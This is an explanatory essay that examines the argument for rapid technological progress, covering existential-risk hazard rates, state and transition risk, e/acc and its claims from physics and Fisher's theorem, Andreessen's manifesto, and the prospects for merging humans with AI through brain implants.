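# The argument that technology must advance fast because the alternative is stagnation or extinction

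## What the argument says and what it assumes

The argument for fast technological progress holds that a civilisation which slows down will stagnate, that a stagnant civilisation will eventually die or waste its prospects, and that humanity should therefore advance technology quickly. Its defenders include technology founders, growth economists and philosophers. Many of them now focus on artificial intelligence (AI), though the argument covers all technology. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress in 2020, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", and that people who fear new technology are wrong to see a choice between safe stagnation and risky growth.

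Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Technology can bring a far better future than the present.
2. Without fast progress, civilisation stagnates.
3. A stagnant civilisation eventually perishes, or survives and wastes its prospects.
4. The dangers of speed are smaller than the dangers of delay.

So progress should be fast.

Few people dispute premise 1. The economist Tyler Cowen supports it in Cato Unbound (2019) by asking whether one would rather live in Denmark or Burkina Faso, and in the Denmark of today or of 1930. He reasons that if much greater wealth is good for nearly everyone, then so are the choices that bring higher rates of sustainable growth. Cowen counts leisure and the state of the environment as part of wealth. This step of the argument does not depend on a claim about extinction.

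Much of the argument depends on premise 2, which is easy to overlook. Premises 1 and 3 count against a complete halt, but they are compatible with progress continuing indefinitely at half its present speed. Premise 2 rules this out by asserting that slow progress will eventually stop. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the value of progress and the value of speeding it up as separate questions. Progress may be better than stasis, and worth protecting if it is fragile, but it doesn't follow that faster progress is better than slower progress.

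Premise 3 is partly a forecast about whether wars, plagues or asteroids would destroy a stagnant civilisation, and partly a value judgement about whether such a civilisation would waste its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 classification, which Goff (2025) restates, counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity lasts a long time but never gets beyond a level of technology far below the theoretical limit. On that definition, a permanent halt is a catastrophe even if nobody dies of it. Someone content with a long, comfortable and technologically modest future can reject the value judgement without disputing the facts.

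Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a world in which civilisation is almost certain to be devastated once technology reaches a certain level, perhaps because do-it-yourself biology lets anyone with basic training kill millions. If the real world is like that and nothing else changes, faster progress means reaching that level sooner.

### Three reasons for speed

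Defenders of rapid technological progress often fail to distinguish between three reasons for it. One is the survival of the species. Aschenbrenner, in Works in Progress, compares humanity to a ship on a stormy ocean. If the ship stays where it is, a wave will eventually capsize it, so the crew should make for the far shore without delay. On this argument, the date of arrival matters only to the extent that it changes the chance of arriving at all.

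Another reason to advance fast is that doing so could save people who are alive now. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field, could cure disease and reverse ageing. This reason fits the person-affecting view in ethics, which counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. The impersonal view also counts the value of future lives whose existence depends on present choices.

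Another reason given for speed is that a great future would arrive sooner, whoever lives in it. Ord examines this by drawing the quality of human life as a curve that rises over time and asking what happens if every kind of progress, moral and institutional as well as technical, moves forward by a year. The curve shifts to the left, and people are better off at almost every date. But the curve has to end at some point. If it ends on a fixed date, say when the sun burns out, humanity gives up a year at today's quality and gets an extra year at the final, much higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, through some invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year and gains nothing in return. Ord likens this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes, where the listener reaches the best songs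 sooner but hears one song fewer. He does not try to settle which kind of ending is likelier, but he objects that the usual case for progress is made without considering the question.

One can accept any of these reasons and reject the other two. A person who takes the impersonal view and thinks in millions of years may care a great deal about survival but not mind a century's delay if it makes the transition even slightly safer. A seventy-year-old who counts only existing people may want superintelligence soon, even if that lowers humanity's chances of survival, because they would otherwise die at the usual age. Someone who believes that the pace of technology doesn't affect the risk of extinction, and that no cure for ageing will come in time for anyone now living, can still want later generations to enjoy a richer world sooner.

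The reasons also need different evidence. Proof that AI will soon cure cancer would strengthen the argument that faster progress saves people alive today, but it would add almost no support to the argument that civilisation needs faster progress to survive. A writer who moves from the daily death toll to the fate of civilisation therefore needs separate evidence for the second claim.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

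The claim that a stagnant civilisation eventually perishes is a claim about its hazard rate, the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and never changes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 99.9% in any one year, about 37% over 1,000 years (0.999^1,000), and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years. If the constant rate were lower, catastrophe would tend to come later, but it would still come eventually.

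Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general rule. Write δ(t) for the hazard rate at time t. Adding up δ(t) over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of surviving for ever is

S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt from now onward.

If X is infinite, as it is for any constant hazard rate above zero, S is zero. If X is finite, S is above zero. For a hazard rate that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, X is about 0.14, which gives humanity an 87% chance of surviving for ever (setting aside natural disasters, which the formula ignores). If faster progress makes the rate halve every fifty years, X drops to about 0.07 and the chance rises to 93%. This survival argument for speed works only if the hazard rate does fall. Economists and philosophers use the term "time of perils" for the hypothesis that the rate is high now but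 will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their simplest model gives no reason to believe this hypothesis, and that without such a reason the advice to accelerate rests on "blind hope".

"Eventually" may also be very far off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the annual risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, below 1 in 870,000. A civilisation facing only these risks would have about a 99% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. So premise 3 becomes pressing only if existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, add substantially to that risk.

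A contributor to the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised the related worry that humanity might stand at the foot of a mountain of risk, with a low hazard rate now and a very high peak ahead, in which case stopping might be better than climbing. To use invented numbers, if the present risk of extinction is 0.01% a year and the climb carries a 50% chance of extinction, stopping gives the better chance of surviving for any period up to nearly 7,000 years. Climbing is better over longer periods, and only climbing offers any chance of surviving forever. Much of the disagreement about stagnation is therefore about how far ahead to look.

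### State risk and transition risk

The danger discussed so far is a state risk, which lasts as long as a civilisation stays at a given level of technology. For example, if a civilisation cannot deflect asteroids, each further year of exposure adds to its total risk of a strike. A transition risk comes from developing or deploying a new technology. The usual example is the creation of superintelligence, which might go wrong whether it happens in 2030 or 2130. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* ("step risk" is another name for transition risk), the distinction seems to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

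Faster progress shortens exposure to a state risk but doesn't necessarily reduce a transition risk. If ten future inventions each have a 2% chance of destroying humanity when introduced, the chance of surviving all ten is about 82%, whether they arrive within a century or over a millennium. Never making the last five would raise it to about 90%, so stagnation would protect humanity in this case. Delay can also help if people use the time to lower the 2% risk, and haste can hurt if it raises that risk.

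The argument therefore depends largely on which kind of risk is greater, and the sources disagree. The EA Forum entry associates state risk with nature and transition risk with human activity, and concludes that most of the danger lies in moving to new states. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their main models on human-made state risk, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and treat transition risk separately, with less definite results. One technology can carry both kinds of risk. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, a danger that passed within moments, but the nuclear arsenals built afterward have remained dangerous ever since.

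### Stagnation and slower growth

Stagnation means a lasting halt, or near halt, in technological progress, which is very different from slower growth. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes ten times richer in about 116 years. At 1% it takes about 231 years, and at zero it never happens. If safety comes with wealth or technology, the slower economy usually faces more cumulative risk on the way, but the stagnant one stays exposed forever, so doom is certain only in the stagnant case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out an exception. The hazard rate might fall so slowly that its sum over time is still infinite, in which case a permanent increase in speed could make survival possible where it was not before.

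In the abstract of the research paper behind his essay, Aschenbrenner warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause followed by a return to the old path would reduce the chance of long-run survival by about 1%. That is a serious loss to anyone who values the far future, but it is far from making extinction certain. The pause proposed in the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 was much smaller. It would have stopped the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for six months, without restricting other technology.

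Acceleration means making technology reach each level sooner than it otherwise would, either in every field or in one. The simplest result in favour of speed applies to all technology, including safeguards, advancing together, so it does not justify speeding up one dangerous field ahead of the others.

### The word "accelerationism"

"Accelerationism" has had several meanings, some of them conflicting. The word appeared in Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, but its current use began with the critic Benjamin Noys's 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. Noys was attacking an idea he found in French philosophers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, who had wondered whether pushing capitalism's disruptive tendencies further might be the way out of it.

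The British philosopher Nick Land had already adapted that idea at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He and his colleagues imagined capitalism as a process that drives itself and would end with machines surpassing humanity. In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing version. They wanted to take over capitalism's technology, especially automation, and use it to move beyond capitalism.

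Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, dates from 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and worry a great deal about AI. One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes his summary: "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". Land has expressed support for e/acc, but its adherents mostly want markets and technology to flourish and don't want to bring capitalism down.

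Far-right extremists also use the word "accelerationism" for a strategy of racial violence meant to collapse society and clear the way for a white ethnostate. None of the writers on technology and growth discussed above advocates this.

### Who holds which position

Effective accelerationists come closest to holding all four premises in full, and they add a theory from physics that growth is a tendency of nature. According to The New Atlantis, the founders say they support work on making AI reliable but oppose basing the pace of development on fear. Members of the related progress-studies movement, which grew out of a 2019 article by Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, also fear stagnation, but they focus on practical obstacles to housing, clean energy and scientific research.

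Aschenbrenner and his fellow economist Philip Trammell base their argument on the survival of the species. The later version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, which is a more guarded position than a call for maximum speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper bases its argument on the lives of existing people. Under many assumptions, it favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

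In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and the question of whether the world's population consents to the gamble. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, want a global ban on advanced AI. Even they do not advocate stagnation for its own sake, since by Bostrom's account they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

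Others reject the choice between fast and slow. Supporters of differential technological development want to speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a related approach, d/acc, which would accelerate technologies that favour defence and decentralisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly agree, conceding that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well cut the risk of pandemics more than any change in the overall speed of research.

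## Effective accelerationism: growth as a tendency of nature

Like other advocates of progress, effective accelerationists hope that technology will make people richer. They add a claim about physics, that the universe itself tends towards growth, and believe that people should help it along. Guillaume Verdon, under the pen name Beff, set out this claim as a list of short points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022.

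### The argument in the movement's own terms

The argument starts with how living things use energy. They take in free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and use some of it to maintain and copy themselves. They give off the rest as heat, which raises the entropy, roughly the disorder, of their surroundings. The physicist Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. He called this dissipative adaptation. Scientific American reported his view that the origin and evolution of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". Beff goes further and writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

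He then applies the idea to larger and larger things, starting with evolution, which he treats as a special case because things that copy themselves multiply the consumers of free energy. Intelligence has the same effect on a shorter timescale, since an animal that recognises patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime. He calls companies and states "meta-organisms" made of many intelligent agents. In a capitalist economy they compete for resources, which tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Beff concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

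He recommends that society let many people try many things and keep what works. He bases this on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which he takes to mean that a population improves faster the more its members differ in fitness. In a footnote, he imagines an archipelago of "network states", each with its own form of government, competing for members and capital.

On this view, regulators cannot do the same job. They see only part of a chaotic system, rely on simple models of it, and receive information that has degraded on its way up a hierarchy. Beff argues that even total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human can understand. Corruption at the top would also spread downward. Central control suppresses variety to make society easier to manage, so a more adaptive society eventually outperforms a centrally controlled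 one. Keeping civilisation in a static equilibrium is therefore "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

### Nick Land's theory of capital

Beff credits the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, whose *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* explains it through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which corrects any drift from a set temperature. Land thinks capitalism runs on positive feedback. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and each round speeds up the next, with less and less need for human direction. "It grows in order to grow," he writes, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He also thinks the process leaves people ever less time to decide anything about it, so a public debate about acceleration will start too late to matter.

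According to the journalist Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, e/acc also borrowed Land's "techno-capital singularity", the point at which technology outstrips human ability to contain it. But Land doesn't promise anyone a better life. He calls the process nihilistic and describes it as something that happens to people, whereas Beff asks people to join in. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who reads Land as welcoming human extinction caused by an artificial superintelligence and considers his view far from what most accelerationists now believe.

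Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave a much milder account of e/acc when he objected to a critic's description of it. He said that it was nonpartisan, that he was a moderate Democrat, and that its aim was "as much human abundance as possible". In *Effective Accelerationism*, Xenogothic (2023), a blogger from an earlier generation of accelerationists, was amused to see a supporter confirm that e/acc was a centrist version of accelerationism.

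Tan's standard is human abundance, whereas Beff has no particular allegiance to biological life. A future in which machines replaced people and went on growing could therefore count as a success for Beff, but it would fail Tan's standard.

### Andreessen's manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience on 16 October 2023 with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It runs to 5,221 words, most of them about his faith in technology and his dislike of regulation, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Andreessen named Land and Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

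Andreessen argues that lasting economic growth has to come from technology because population growth is slowing and natural resources are limited. Andreessen and Grosser's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), an artist's redaction that keeps mostly the words about growth and markets, preserves his phrases "grow or die" and "not growing is stagnation". "Not growing is stagnation" is true almost by definition, but it doesn't count against slower growth. "Grow or die" is a forecast, and it needs evidence that societies collapse when they stop growing.

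His case for markets is close to Beff's. Fortune (2023) reports that he believes free markets lift people out of poverty, while centralised systems have no need to look after the individual. He writes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation never ends but "spirals continuously upward". Fortune's reporter noted that he ignores hundreds of years of market crashes. The long-run trend has still risen over the last two centuries, but only because economies survived their crashes. We cannot infer from that trend whether civilisation would survive a much worse failure.

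The most quoted passage, reproduced by 404 Media, is Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had someone not blocked it, are "a form of murder". The 404 Media writer replied that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology. A separate article in Fortune (2023) raised the questions of who was calling for slower AI in medicine and how to account for the lives that AI could end. The second question is the strongest objection, because "any deceleration" covers both delaying an AI system that discovers drugs, which may well lead to deaths, and delaying one that helps people make pathogens, which may save lives. Even a correct count of deaths from delay would not show whether a slower civilisation dies out.

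### Does physics favour intelligence?

England published two results that popular accounts often run together. The earlier one concerns copying. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, asked how much heat a bacterium must release to become two bacteria. He derived the inequality

β⟨Q⟩ + ln π + ΔS ≥ 0

Here ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released, β is one divided by the temperature (in energy units), π is the probability that the system goes back from two bacteria to one in the time a division takes, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. A bacterium almost never falls apart into its ingredients, so π is tiny and its logarithm is a large negative number. The heat must be large enough to offset this term.

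This sets a minimum for the heat released in copying, and the minimum is higher for faster copying and longer-lasting copies. England estimated that *E. coli*, dividing every 20 minutes, releases less than three times the minimum, and he found this efficiency remarkable. For a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour, he put the minimum at 7 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 that the reaction supplies. DNA is much more durable, which raises its minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy it at that speed. Beff writes that consuming free energy faster is "more optimal", but a microbe that gave off ten times the heat for the same growth would also satisfy England's inequality, and it would be wasting food. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) likewise concludes that higher dissipation allows faster growth, which is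 a weaker claim than that dissipation causes it.

Dissipative adaptation itself comes from later work. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a large number of particles at a constant surrounding temperature while an outside force pushes on them. They compared the chances of two possible outcomes, A and B:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(A)/R(B)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

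Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as the outcome. R is the probability of the reverse transition, which is higher when there are fewer barriers. Ψ is the average heat released during the transition, and Φ corrects for how much that heat fluctuates. All else being equal, the outcome that releases more heat is more likely. Perunov and his colleagues argue that driven systems therefore generally tend to settle into states that formed by absorbing and dissipating energy reliably. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* described early tests that seemed to support this argument.

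Physics gives Beff's argument some support, but the condition "everything else equal" is hard to meet. Barriers may be so high that a system never reaches an arrangement that would dissipate a great deal of energy.

The word "exponentially" is a bigger problem. The exponential law behind these results relates the probability of a path to the probability of its reverse. Suppose path A releases 10 units of heat and path B releases 5, in the natural units for a given temperature. Then A is about 22,000 times likelier than A run backwards, and B is about 150 times likelier than B run backwards. The system could still take B half the time and A once in a thousand tries. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same objection, which he credits to an anonymous referee. He calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and cites a simulation by Kachman, Owen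 and England in which absorbed energy drove a toy chemical system into states that were worse at absorbing energy.

Living things do not always work better when they dissipate more energy, either. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, studied molecular motors, daily biological clocks and how senses adjust to a stimulus. In some conditions, each performed worse when it dissipated more power.

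The step to intelligence has the least support. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) comes closest to supporting it. The paper considers structures that live off energy differences created by other structures, and argues that physics favours such higher levels over long periods. That fits Beff's picture of complexity building on complexity. But the energy differences shrink at each level, so the structures at the top have to be very efficient, which gives little reason to expect ever greater consumption. According to Nautilus (2016), England avoids words like "consciousness" and "information" because they are too loaded. His equations don't distinguish conscious intelligences from unconscious "zombie" ones, though Beff claims that the unconscious ones will be at a thermodynamic disadvantage.

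Thermodynamics also doesn't imply that a static civilisation will die out. In physics, a system in equilibrium has nothing driving it any more, and a living thing in that state is dead. But a society with unchanging technology would still eat, burn fuel and give off heat. It would be like Marsh's example of a resistor carrying a constant current, which stays out of equilibrium for as long as the current flows. A war or an asteroid strike might destroy such a society, but the second law of thermodynamics gives no extra reason to expect its destruction.

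### What Fisher's theorem proves

Beff's reading of Fisher is correct in a simple case. Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a share p of the population and grows at a rate f, which is its fitness. Write f̄ for the average fitness. A type that grows faster than average gains share, and a little calculus gives

df̄/dt = Σ p(f − f̄)² + Σ p(df/dt)

where both sums run over all the types. The first sum is the variance in fitness. The second is the average change in the fitness of the types themselves. If each type's fitness never changes, the second sum is zero and average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance. With two types in equal numbers, one growing at 1% a year and the other at 3%, the average starts at 2% and at first rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. As the faster type takes over, the variance shrinks and the improvement stops.

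Fisher's own theorem, from 1930, covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to natural selection. That part equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, according to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020). "Additive" means that the calculation adds up the average effect of each gene and leaves out the special effects of gene combinations. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* notes that the calculation also holds those average effects constant while gene frequencies change.

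Predicting that average fitness will rise requires much more than this. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives a textbook version of the prediction, which assumes an infinitely large population without mutation, and remarks that such assumptions generally fail. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) lists other assumptions that commentators have needed, including random mating and no effect of crowding on fitness, and argues that Fisher never meant to describe the long-term path of a population. Warren Ewens, who gave a full proof of the theorem in 1989, concluded that it fell short of the biological claim Fisher had made for it.

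Selection can even lower average fitness. *The purpose of adaptation* describes a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, so selection favours them and selfishness spreads. Everyone ends up worse off because everyone has more selfish neighbours. The same could happen to companies if those that skimped on safety tests launched first and won customers, until all of them skimped. Selection acting on differences in fitness would then have made the market as a whole more dangerous.

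*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves a modified theorem in which the variance in fitness determines how fast the mix of types changes, even when the simple prediction of rising fitness fails. Part of Beff's point therefore survives, since variety can speed up change, though the change may be for the worse. But only variance in success counts. A thousand different products that sell equally well have none, while a plague that spares half the population creates a lot of it. The theorem therefore doesn't support Beff's advice to encourage variance "in all variables".

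Selection also needs a population to select from. When a company fails, others remain and can learn from its mistakes. Humanity is a single civilisation, so if it builds something that kills everyone, no rival that chose better will take its place.

### Can anyone steer?

The case against central control does not depend on the work of England or Fisher. It is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a planner can never gather the local knowledge people act on in a market. This is a strong argument against letting a ministry decide what a new technology is for, because thousands of firms will probably find uses that no official would have imagined.

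This argument is weaker against rules that guard against a particular danger. A thermostat needs no model of the weather because it only has to measure the room's temperature and respond. Similarly, a regulator can, without forecasting the whole economy, stop the release of a product when a test reveals a serious hazard, though the test may be bad. If civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to foresee a regulation's effects, nobody can promise that acceleration will turn out well either.

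Beff could reply that trial and error needs no forecast, since people can drop whatever fails. That works as long as failures stay small. Competitors can learn from a start-up's bankruptcy, but an engineered pandemic may leave few people alive to learn from it. It matters more here whether the worst mistakes with advanced technology would be survivable than whether markets make better decisions than governments, and Beff hardly discusses the first question in the notes.

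His prediction that adaptive societies outperform static ones is plausible, but it concerns competition between societies. A static society may lose influence, territory or independence to a faster rival, but humanity survives. If every country slowed down together, there would be no faster rival, and the "catastrophic failure" would need another cause.

### From what nature does to what people should do

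Beff writes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" (his quotation marks). In a reply, one reader imagines a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because, he says, the universe wills that she die and return her nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to the soil for younger living things. The doctor spends the visit explaining the science of decay, and the reader asks whether you find this persuasive.

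Everything the doctor says about nitrogen may be true, but it gives him no reason to withhold treatment. Medicine exists largely to resist what nature would otherwise do. Even if England had proved that matter tends towards ever greater consumption of energy, people would still have to decide whether to help. And if physics did make growth overwhelmingly likely, growth would hardly need a movement, and a few regulators couldn't stop it.

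Beff's partial answer is that, to preserve life and intelligence, people should look for energy beyond the Earth, where most of it is. This argument starts from a goal that many people share, so it doesn't depend on the idea that people should obey the universe. But it needs evidence that moving fast makes survival more likely, and thermodynamics doesn't provide any.

The best reply for e/acc is to drop the physics and keep the economics. People can believe that competing firms discover more than committees do, that regulation often protects incumbents, and that growth has made billions of people better off, all without relying on dissipative adaptation. Tan's defence of e/acc requires only these economic beliefs. This version values growth for what it does for people, so the cancer analogy doesn't apply to it.

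But if growth is good because it benefits people, as that reply implies, it is reasonable to slow a technology that harms them or puts risk on people who never agreed to it. The economic argument supports a strong presumption in favour of letting people experiment, but it does not show that progress should always be as fast as possible, or that a civilisation that slows down will die.

### The movement's recent history

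E/acc grew through online chats and jokes before it moved offline. Roose describes a party in a San Francisco nightclub in November 2023, where the musician Grimes played a set and a banner read "Accelerate or Die". The party was called "Keep AI Open", and its organisers wanted developers to publish AI software freely so that big corporations could not control it. Soon afterwards, Forbes revealed that Beff was Verdon, who then became the movement's public face. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon for a podcast, presented e/acc as a cultural answer to "degrowth and doomer movements".

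In 2025 Verdon was still developing computer chips at Extropic, which he co-founded in 2022. The chips compute with probabilities instead of fixed ones and zeros. Andreessen's firm has continued to publicize his manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about the essay, under the label "Perennial". The e/acc name seems to have faded from social media by then.

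The quarrel between effective accelerationists and effective altruists has continued. In September 2026, Brühl wrote in the Süddeutsche Zeitung article *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen* that the fear of AI ending humanity had become mainstream, and credited this to effective altruism. He quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who had told CBS that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In Washington, effective altruists were fighting the Trump White House over AI safety. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* traces that fight to a Department of Defense post that called for "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The slogan attacks the accelerationists' main adversary, but it appeals to the nation rather than to the universe, as Beff did.

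## Joining biological and artificial intelligence, or giving way to machines

Garry Tan judges progress by human abundance, while Beff would be content with a civilisation of machines, so "accelerate or die" doesn't specify who should survive. Some accelerationists expect people to merge with AI, while others expect machines to replace people and consider that good enough. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests that most e/acc supporters want neither and expect AI to remain a tool for humanity.

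### The case for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for merging with machines in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Computers improve exponentially while the brain hardly changes, so he concluded that machine intelligence would overtake biological intelligence. He thought people could keep up by adding machine intelligence to their own minds. He expected robots the size of blood cells to eventually travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to external computers.

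The artificial part of a mind would be small at first, but it would keep growing. If, for illustration, it started with 1% of the brain's capacity and doubled every year, it would overtake the brain in the seventh year, and after fourteen years the brain would supply less than 1% of the total. Kurzweil would say the same person is still there, because the change was gradual and nobody died along the way, but a sceptic could call it a slow replacement of that person.

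Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks a faster link between people and computers would help people keep up with AI and guide it. People read a screen quickly but answer slowly with their fingers, so a fast AI would have to wait a very long time for each instruction. In 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he forecast links of 100 or 1,000 bits per second in the years to come, and perhaps a million within five years. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

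### What limits the exchange

Something other than their fingers may be slowing people down. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while everything a person deliberately does amounts to about 10. They give the example of an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

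Speech is somewhat faster. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research showing that it carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages, because speakers of faster languages pack less information into each syllable. But if thought runs at tens of bits per second, a wire that could carry a million bits per second would usually have almost all of its capacity unused.

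The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that this estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would make the total far higher. But he told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Conscious tasks matter most for Musk's argument, since steering an AI is mostly deliberate.

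### What implants can do in 2026

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years when he received his implant on 28 January 2024. Vance writes in *The Merge* that a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Software turns the electrical activity there into cursor movements. The hardware has been unreliable at times. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled back, and only about 400 of the second patient's 1,024 electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

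Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. By then the American drug regulator had also cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company uses to apply for approval. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that Neuralink has not said how many people will take part in the trial. Musk had announced much faster growth. *Elon Musk*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes his plan for "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery in 2026.

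People can now control computers through brain implants much faster than before. Three people who tested earlier implants in a 2017 Stanford study managed between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. According to Neuralink's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an able-bodied person using a mouse manages 8 to 10 bits per second, and several of the company's participants have reached that range. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving ten fingers, each assigned to a letter. In October 2026 the company claimed a cursor record of 11.32 bits per second, which it said was better than most able-bodied people can do. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, notes that nobody has independently checked the comparison.

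Other groups have matched or beaten some of these results. Two paralysed people in the BrainGate research programme typed at up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Decoding speech is faster. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a woman whose implant picked up her attempts to speak.

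*Think Fast*, from the competitor Paradromics, reports the highest rate, more than 200 bits per second, on a test the company designed. The test measures how much information the device can read from the brain, not how much a person can deliberately send, and Paradromics warns that the result may not carry over to other uses.

These results are remarkable for people who cannot move. As evidence for the merger argument, they show that an implant can now roughly replace a hand on a mouse. To reach Musk's million bits per second, Neuralink would need a rate nearly 90,000 times its record.

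### Bostrom's doubts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that healthy people would risk bleeding and infection from a brain implant for benefits they could get from a screen and keyboard. He pointed out that the eye already sends the brain about ten million bits per second. The brain needs time to make sense of what arrives, so sending it more data would not make anyone think much faster. Removing that limit would require upgrading nearly all of the brain, and he remarked that a prosthesis for the whole brain would itself be artificial general intelligence.

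Bostrom saw a further obstacle in how brains store ideas. Files on two computers can share a format, but each brain represents a concept through its own pattern of connections. Before a computer could send a brain a finished thought, it would have to learn how that brain represents concepts, or the brain would have to learn how the computer does, and people already have language for this purpose.

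A defender of merging can reply that nobody has yet given a brain a really new channel. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that existing estimates of human speed come from people using natural bodies and fixed tasks. Perhaps someone who grew up with an implant would learn to do things with it that no typist can do. But the paper also suggests that how fast the brain forms its next decision may grow more slowly than the number of electrodes.

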